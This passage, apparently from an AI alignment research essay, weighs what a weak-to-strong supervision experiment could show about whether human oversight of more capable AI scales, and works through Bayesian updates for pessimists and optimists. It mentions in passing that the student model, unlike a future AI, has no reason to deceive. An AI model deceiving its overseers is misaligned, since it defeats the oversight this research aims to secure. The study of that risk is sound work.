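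A pessimist could accept the fresh problems, the demanding ceiling and the fixed method, because they remove most of the ways to get a high PGR by accident. But a "yes" would not resolve the main worries. The supervisor makes a small model's mistakes rather than a person's, and the student has no reason to deceive anyone. The largest student has 100 times its supervisor's compute, while Leike's rough guess for the first automated alignment researcher was a gap of up to 10,000 times. A pessimist might therefore give a "yes" a 60 per cent chance even if oversight fails.

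These objections change what each side should conclude. A pessimist might give oversight a 10 per cent chance of scaling and expect a "yes" with probability 0.9 if it does. If the probability of a "yes" when oversight fails to scale is 0.2, a "yes" raises the pessimist's estimate to 33 per cent; if it is 0.6, only to 14 per cent. An optimist might start at 90 per cent and expect a "no" with probability 0.8 if oversight fails to scale. If the probability of a "no" when oversight does scale is 0.1, a "no" lowers the optimist's estimate to 53 per cent; if it is 0.4, only to 82 per cent.

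Both sides should therefore publish these conditional probabilities, along with their forecasts, before the experiment runs. If the probabilities are close to the second pair of figures, the experiment won't do much to resolve the disagreement, and the two sides can change the design before anyone pays for it. For example, they could replace the small supervisor with people who aren't experts in the subject. This would answer the optimist's complaint about the supervisor and the pessimist's complaint about whose mistakes the student learns from, but it would cost far more because people would have to label thousands of solutions.
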